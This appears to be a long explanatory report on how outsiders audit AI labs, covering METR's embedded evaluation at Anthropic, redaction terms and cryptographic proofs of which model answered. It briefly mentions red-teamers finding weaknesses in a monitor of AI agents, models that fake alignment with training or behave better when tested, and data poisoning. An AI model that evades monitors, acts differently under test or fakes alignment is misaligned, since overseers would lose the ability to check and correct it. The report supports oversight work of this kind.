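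The biggest obstacle for outside testers is that the company holds the records of users' conversations. If it also chooses which ones to share, it can shape the result, much as a vendor does when it picks the projects for an audit. Real conversations are probably the best starting point for a test, but the company's sample should not be the only one. The UK's AI Security Institute partly avoided this problem by using records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. A hospital could similarly collect questions from consenting patients and replay them each time the vendor updates the medicines chatbot.

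## Evaluators working inside AI labs: assurance levels, access and redaction

When an AI lab supplies the conversations for a test, it decides what the tester sees. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its own staff, and who can search the records and question employees directly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began giving this kind of access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR had already spent much of that autumn studying the company's research from its internal data, but the published report omitted most of the evidence that METR considered most important.

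### Outside assessment before 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) reported that most outsiders assessing the leading labs relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. When a lab did let assessors see more, it usually negotiated a separate contract whose terms were rarely public. The lab could strongly influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

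The paper proposes regular audits of companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would check what the company claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. They would look at four kinds of risk:

- people misusing the AI deliberately, for example in cyberattacks;
- the AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend;
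- thieves stealing a model or users' data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI.

These audits would examine the whole company, not only its products. A lab's own staff may use a new model long before customers do, and an auditor who tests only released products would miss it. Auditors would therefore need to see how the company trains its models and divides up its computing power, read the records of its decisions, and interview staff. They would also choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's tests.

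### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Scope | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | The best existing practice, and a suggested minimum for frontier AI |
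| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the result | The full range | Not yet feasible |

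Suppose a lab claims that none of its models could do most of its researchers' work, but it has a secret model that can. An AAL-1 auditor might test the lab's best-known model thoroughly, confirm the claim for that model, and never learn about the secret one. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of hearing about it from interviews with researchers or internal records, unless managers had removed the records and told staff to keep quiet. An AAL-3 auditor would trust the records less and look for other evidence that they were complete. Only AAL-4 auditors could confirm that a lab had no such model.

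Labs have models that they never release. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, describes one called Model 2 that is for internal use only. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic calls it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic disclosed the model voluntarily, and an outsider testing its products could not have found it.

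Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons, and recommend research and early trials to make them achievable. One technical difficulty is ruling out a secret model. An auditor can confirm that a model exists by running it, but to show that there are no others, the auditor would have to account for all the computing power that could have trained one. The company's own logs are not enough, because a company that hides a model can also edit them. Auditors would also need a way to analyse information that the company considers too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise this information, but the auditors would then have to be able to trust the summaries.

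Three of the paper's authors work at METR. METR therefore helped write the scale that readers might use to judge its work, though this does not make the levels wrong.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a 12 September 2026 essay that urged AI companies to slow down. A slowdown is hard to verify from outside because a company could delay its releases and keep building more capable models in private. Amodei wanted every frontier company to admit evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

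Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions. It looks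 for evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. They should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially.

Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio works on biosecurity and will presumably concentrate on biological risks. Accenture is a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, attack them as an adversary would, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one lab, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains if they trust the technology.

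Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled who should pay them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Access at other labs

OpenAI has let outsiders in for shorter and narrower projects. METR's *Updates* include an October 2026 exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Such exercises produce findings that the company can act on immediately, but they don't show how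 the company behaves during the rest of the year.

METR also tests some models from both companies before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to METR's website, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR and supplied access and tokens, the units of text by which labs measure and sell model use. These pilots are a much smaller commitment than giving a team continuing access to internal tools. A company that signed the White House accord could probably keep its pledge on outside assessment without having evaluators work inside the company.

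OpenAI's contracts also allow redactions. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. Sato said that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for the company to review a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Readers can judge redactions much better with a list like this, even though they cannot see the missing text.

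### Vetoes and redaction rights

METR's reviews of Anthropic appeared on very different terms, even within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2026. All the reviews in the table concern the August Risk Report or the research it describes.

| | Review of 20 October | Review and assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Risks from AI that speeds up AI research |
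| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | A private version of the Risk Report, extensive internal data and interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the assessment |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the new access, and they expect different terms in future. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but did not change their conclusions.

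That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can mislead readers about a company's overall record even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators write 20 reviews of a company, eight of them critical, and the company blocks half of the critical ones. Readers then see 16 reviews, four of them critical, so the critical share appears to be 25% when it is really 40%. They cannot correct for this unless they know how many reviews the company blocked.

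A company whose only control over an evaluator's report is redaction can't withhold the conclusion, but it can remove the reasons for it. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might mistake an argument weakened by redactions for METR's full argument.

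The November terms let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", whereas Amodei's essay had listed three categories. The difference may be small in practice, because a company can describe almost anything it has not published as proprietary. The promise not to remove a finding for being unfavourable therefore depends on someone checking the stated reason for each redaction. An evaluator that has read the full text is well placed to check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and also covers the redactions in the public version.

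Another review shows what evaluators can find when they read more than the public version. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, which a report giving only METR's conclusion would not have revealed.

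### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The 5 November assessment concerns whether AI is speeding up AI development. If it is, each model may help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

METR's staff worked on their study of Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 1,100 hours. This was a little over half the time AstraZeneca's audit required. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

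According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company let METR see more than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not check for itself how capable they were.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

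The public part of the argument relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

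The choice of starting period could also make the later increase look larger than it was, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025.

The unreleased models' scores made a lasting acceleration in Anthropic's progress more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. METR also knew when each unreleased model had become available to most employees, which outside testing could not have shown, so it could place these models on the same timeline as the released ones.

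METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

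In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in the time that one used to take may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail. Evaluators therefore need evidence besides interviews, even when everyone answers honestly.

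### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator came out at 1.97.

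The public wording was literally accurate as a summary of the central estimate, and Anthropic could defend it as its best judgement because it expected the true number to be lower. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that Anthropic thought the number might have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

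The number matters because of a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. A company close to such a threshold has a motive to say it is still below it.

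METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that the company had already met it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, so this reading is based on the public text. The slow period before late 2025 is a reason for caution, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, not a typical one.

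METR could settle this because it had both versions of the report and was free to say how they differed. The public version alone would not have been enough for outsiders to settle it.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other AI companies speed up. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

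Anthropic's reason is plausible. The best evidence about what speeds up AI research is likely to be useful to anyone trying to do so, and if other labs used it, publication could increase the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own.

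But a company that wanted to hide something could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart by counting redactions. They have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, even though they had seen everything. A second evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

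The missing parts were important. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Without it, readers can learn that progress has roughly doubled, but they have little evidence for judging whether it will double again.

A company can reduce the problem by showing the full report to more people without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The board can already demand the company's secrets, so showing it the report adds little risk, but it also adds no outside judgement. A regulator would be a better check on the redactions. Mowshowitz goes further and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that the company would no longer decide what to disclose.

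The publication of METR's main conclusion is also weaker evidence of Anthropic's openness than it might seem. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress may attract investors, even though it worries people who care about safety. The publication of the criticism of the company's wording is better evidence, since it is hard to see how Anthropic gained from it.

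### Whether METR is independent enough

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks embedding could make auditors less impartial. He told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, until the employees are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to see things as the company does.

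*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

Gyges also traces financial connections. METR accepts no payment from labs, but it does accept tokens worth a great deal. A funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR emerged. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects this money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

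METR's replies address some of this. It discloses its social ties and takes no fee that a company could threaten to withhold. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without Anthropic's tokens, although its work would be much harder without access to the labs' models. None of this removes the social ties, and the rule that evaluators should hold no shares in the company does not address them because it covers only financial interests.

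METR's record counts against the strongest version of the charge. METR told readers in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, and in November that Anthropic's wording had left out something important. But METR made the May criticism before it had staff-like access, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms that an evaluator softened or never made. A better test would be to have a second team with no ties to the lab examine the same material. Rotating evaluators between companies might also limit new friendships with lab staff.

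Gyges's second objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody on it can check the work done in the missing roles. Six people cannot do that at a company of Anthropic's size, but they can still investigate particular questions well. Anthropic's money for Accenture might eventually provide many more evaluators, though they would be somewhat less independent.

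Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none. Extra staff would not help an auditor who could not talk to anyone. The arrangement does better on this point, since METR interviewed lab staff who could explain what the data meant. Embedding makes such conversations easier, but it also encourages the friendships that Chiodo worries about.

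The third objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors, who work for the government. Gyges expects METR's staff to bear this in mind when they decide how critical to be. Anthropic has a reason not to end the access, because it has announced the arrangement publicly and people would ask what METR had found. But it could instead refuse more requests or redact more text, which would attract less attention.

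Anthropic writes that the evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. According to an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. That answers the complaint that METR poses as a regulator, but not the complaint that Amodei's comparison with banking invites people to see it as one.

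Chiodo and Edwards are most sceptical about redaction. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to withhold things in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since some details of a lab's security should stay secret and METR's conclusions did reach the public. Edwards predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November assessment supports at least the commercial part of that prediction, because Anthropic's stated reason for redacting concerned competitors.

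### How close this comes to AAL-2

The November assessment involved more access than AAL-1. METR read internal data, spoke to staff and learned about models that Anthropic had not released. METR could also show that a public statement was less informative than a private one, which an auditor relying mainly on the company's published claims could not do.

METR studied one question in depth, which is a narrower scope than AAL-2 requires. An AAL-2 audit would take a broader view of the company's risks, including how well it protects its models from theft. The October review covered a different risk but relied on a single company document, which is closer to AAL-1. The two reviews together do not amount to an AAL-2 audit, because the October review still depends on what Anthropic chose to write.

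The continuing access that began in October could bring METR closer to a higher assurance level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring and with reviews after major events, such as a new model or a serious incident. A team already inside the company can start one of these reviews within days, without negotiating a new contract. METR would get closer still if it could test unreleased models itself, if Anthropic had to explain every request it refused, and if the other evaluators covered the risks that METR did not.

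None of this would rule out deliberate deception. Anthropic supplied METR's benchmark scores and its dates for internal models, and a team of six could not have reconstructed them independently. Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified them. But if a lab left a model out of its records, its embedded evaluators would probably have to learn about it from an employee.

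## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about AI models

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report because Anthropic let it read both. Most auditors never get that much access, and readers of their reports have to trust the auditors. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed methods that could replace some of this trust with evidence a computer can check.

These methods are meant to let a company prove a fact about its model, such as a test score, without revealing the weights, and to let a user check that the model answering today is the one the auditor tested. If the medicines chatbot passed the pharmacist's test and the vendor then switched to a cheaper, equally fluent model, the hospital might not notice. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could make such a switch to save money, that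 an attacker could tamper with the answers, and that judging a model by its output alone is unreliable.

### Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed chips

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a model from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its weights thus commits to one file without revealing it. But the company could still publish the hash of one model and run another, so verification also requires evidence linking the hash to the calculation that produced each answer.

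One way to make this connection is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ana could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

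A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof about a long calculation. The company expresses the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations, then proves that weights with the published hash satisfy them for a given question and answer. In some systems, a hash function generates the unpredictable challenges that Ben gave in the example, so the company can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

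The other way is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to see or alter what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what software the enclave has loaded. Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended secure chips of this kind, among other hardware mechanisms, in 2020.

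### An audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit design that combines enclaves and hashes. The table shows this design applied to the medicines chatbot, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Step | What happens | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | The auditor writes the test questions and the code that scores the answers | The auditor's judgement |
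| 2. Start | An enclave loads published software and signs a statement of what it has loaded, which the vendor and the auditor check | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever examined the software for flaws |
| 3. Loading | The vendor sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them | That nobody can break into the enclave |
| 4. Test | The enclave runs the test and signs a record for a public log: model 7c1e, test a94b, no dangerous doses in 3,000 answers | That the scoring code recognises a dangerous dose |
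| 5. Use | A second enclave loads the vendor's weights, stops unless their hash is 7c1e, and signs each answer together with the question, the hash and the score | The second chip, and the hospital's own software, which has to check the signatures |

The vendor cannot train the chatbot on the questions because it never sees them, and the weights stay hidden from the auditor. pymetrics' auditors, by contrast, worked on a virtual machine that the company provided. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the patient could use the signed answer to prove that it came from the audited model, and the vendor could not blame a different version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take such evidence to a regulator.

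The public log makes it harder to test ten versions and report only the one that passed. Each enclave publishes a signed statement when it starts and another when it finishes, so anyone reading the log could at least see that a run has no result and ask why.

Scoring is harder than it was for the pharmacist, because the code inside the enclave has to score the answers by itself. The pharmacist could list the acceptable doses for each question in advance, or a second AI model could grade the answers, though it might make mistakes. The hospital should also check that the signed statement covers the chatbot's standing instructions and filters, because a hash of the weights alone would stay the same if the vendor deleted a safety instruction.

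### What the enclave prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with about 8 billion weights. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models, and had to compress it to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running without an enclave.

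At these rates, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly four days and cost about $35, which is trivial for an audit. Serving patients this way would be much less practical, since each would wait almost two minutes for an answer. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five. In mid-2025, however, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

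Another weakness is that the design lets a vendor have the compressed model audited but serve the full one, with a signed statement that the first was made from the second. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, although other differences in the set-up caused part of this gap. The signed statement doesn't show whether the two models give the same answers about doses, which the hospital also needs to know.

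Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which here was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that each user can decide which signature to believe. But the weights would then leak if any one of those chips were compromised. Researchers have already broken into several kinds of enclave, for instance by tampering with the computer's memory. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the small technology firm noze, NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters more in an audit than in most uses of enclaves, because the audited company may own the building where the chip is.

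AI companies may adopt this hardware for reasons other than auditing. Anthropic has been studying enclave-like servers with the security firm Pattern Labs, partly to protect its models from theft and its users' data from exposure. If companies install such servers anyway, adding an audit would cost much less.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) showed how a company could publish a test result with a proof that a model with a given hash had produced it. The paper names résumé screeners as a type of model that outsiders often cannot query, so the vendor of the ranking tool could use this method to support its published figures.

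The demonstrations were small. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set totalled less than 100 megabytes. Another demonstration used a small language model similar to GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

Proving takes much longer than answering, so South and colleagues propose that the vendor answer at once and supply the proof later, perhaps only when somebody challenges an answer. If the vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, 300 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. The vendor must not know in advance which answers the hospital will challenge, and it has to keep a record of each calculation.

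The company also has to decide how much of the result to reveal. It can publish every answer with its proof, which lets outsiders calculate other figures, such as the difference between groups. Publishing only a proof of the overall score protects its data better but hides those differences. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has good overall accuracy but works much better on white and male faces. The hospital should therefore ask for a proof of each group's selection rate, since a valid proof that the ranking tool is 85% accurate may not show whether it is fair.

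*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the idea to training with a system called ZkAudit. The company first publishes hashes of its training data and the model's weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data or weights, such as the share of past applicants who were women, along with a proof that it is correct. The auditor learns the model's general structure but not its weights.

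*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that proving how a company trained a model is substantially harder than proving what the model answered, because training takes far more computation and often involves randomness. The survey also describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. A decision tree is much simpler than a language model, but a vendor could use one to build a ranking tool.

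### FlashProve

Until recently, even proofs about answers looked impractical for large language models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic researchers built it with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion weights, 50 times as many as the model in the enclave prototype, but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve is fast partly because its workload depends on the smaller number.

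Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the main measurements:

- The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A single H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.
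- Proving takes between 72 and 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it handles requests in batches. A batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes, so users would normally get the answer first and the proof afterwards.

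An auditor could use such a system for the whole test of the medicines chatbot. If each question and answer totaled 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all 3,000 in about eight hours. The auditor would download 56 gigabytes of proofs and spend about 14 hours checking them. The vendor would see the questions, unlike with the enclave. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would have to fix the random numbers beforehand. Otherwise the vendor could run each question several times and prove only the safest answer.

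Proving every answer in everyday use would multiply the computing bill. Challenging the operator to prove randomly chosen answers is much cheaper. If a chatbot gave a million answers a year, proving 300 of them would add only 2% or 3% to its running cost.

The best method also depends on what the people relying on the audit are willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits that must rely on cryptography alone, sampling for heavy traffic, and enclaves where people will trust the hardware.

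FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. That is enough for a short question about medicines but not for an agent that works for hours. Users have to trust the code too, some of which Claude helped to write. The team therefore stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may still differ, so somebody has to compare them by hand. A flaw in the checking program could let a false proof through, and a flaw in the proving program could leak information about the weights.

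Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Is Working on a System to Confirm the Identity of AI Models* (Sizov, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system. For now, a hospital that wants to know which model is answering has to use other methods.

### Comparing samples of answers

A cheaper method needs no help from the service. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester asks the service and a reference copy of the model the same questions, several times each, and compares the two sets of answers. One different answer is weak evidence of a different model, because a chatbot rarely words its answers the same way twice. But if both sets come from the same model, the service's answers should resemble the reference answers about as closely as the reference answers resemble each other. A statistical test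 shows whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

The researchers applied their test to commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 model and service combinations, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two. Compressing a model to save money or adding a hidden watermark also changes its answers, so the result does not prove that the services cheated their customers. But in those 11 cases, customers who had chosen a model for its test scores were getting a slightly different model from the one that earned the scores.

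*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined the same test with fingerprinting to examine eight model configurations at three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. Fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. At one service, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A dishonest service could send familiar test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

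The tester also needs a trustworthy reference. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model such as Llama, but for a closed model the only reference is usually the developer's own service, so the comparison cannot show whether the developer has switched models. The hospital could partly solve this by repeating fixed questions every month, as with the ranking tool, if the auditor had collected several answers to each question during the audit.

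*TOPLOC* is a compromise between sampling and full proofs. The service sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with its answers, and a checker with the same weights runs the model again and compares the result with the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. It suits open models best, because the checker needs the weights.

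### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can establish that a particular model obtained a particular score, but not that the test was a good one. If the auditor forgot to include children's doses, the enclave would still sign the perfect score. None of these methods rules out evaluation awareness either. A chatbot that recognises test questions and answers them more carefully has the same hash during the test and afterwards, even though its behaviour changes.

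ZkAudit cannot establish that the training data were lawful. It could prove that the vendor trained its model on a certain set of patient records, but not that the patients had agreed or that the hospital had the right to share them. An auditor would have to read the contracts and consent forms to check that. ZkAudit also does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the records before training. The proof would still correctly show that the model was trained on those records, but it would not reveal the manipulation.

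The proofs cover only the models that a company chooses to commit to. A lab could provide a proof for every answer from its public model while its staff used a secret model. Only the highest AI Assurance Levels are meant to rule this out. No proof about a model can show how managers treat employees who report problems, or whether they act on bad results, such as a signed record that the vendor's chatbot failed a test.

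## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Proofs about models are little help in checking promises about a company's conduct, such as to share safety information with the government or to halt a dangerous project. Outsiders usually check these promises by reading and scoring what the company has published. AI companies have jointly made several such promises since 2023.

### How outsiders score a promise

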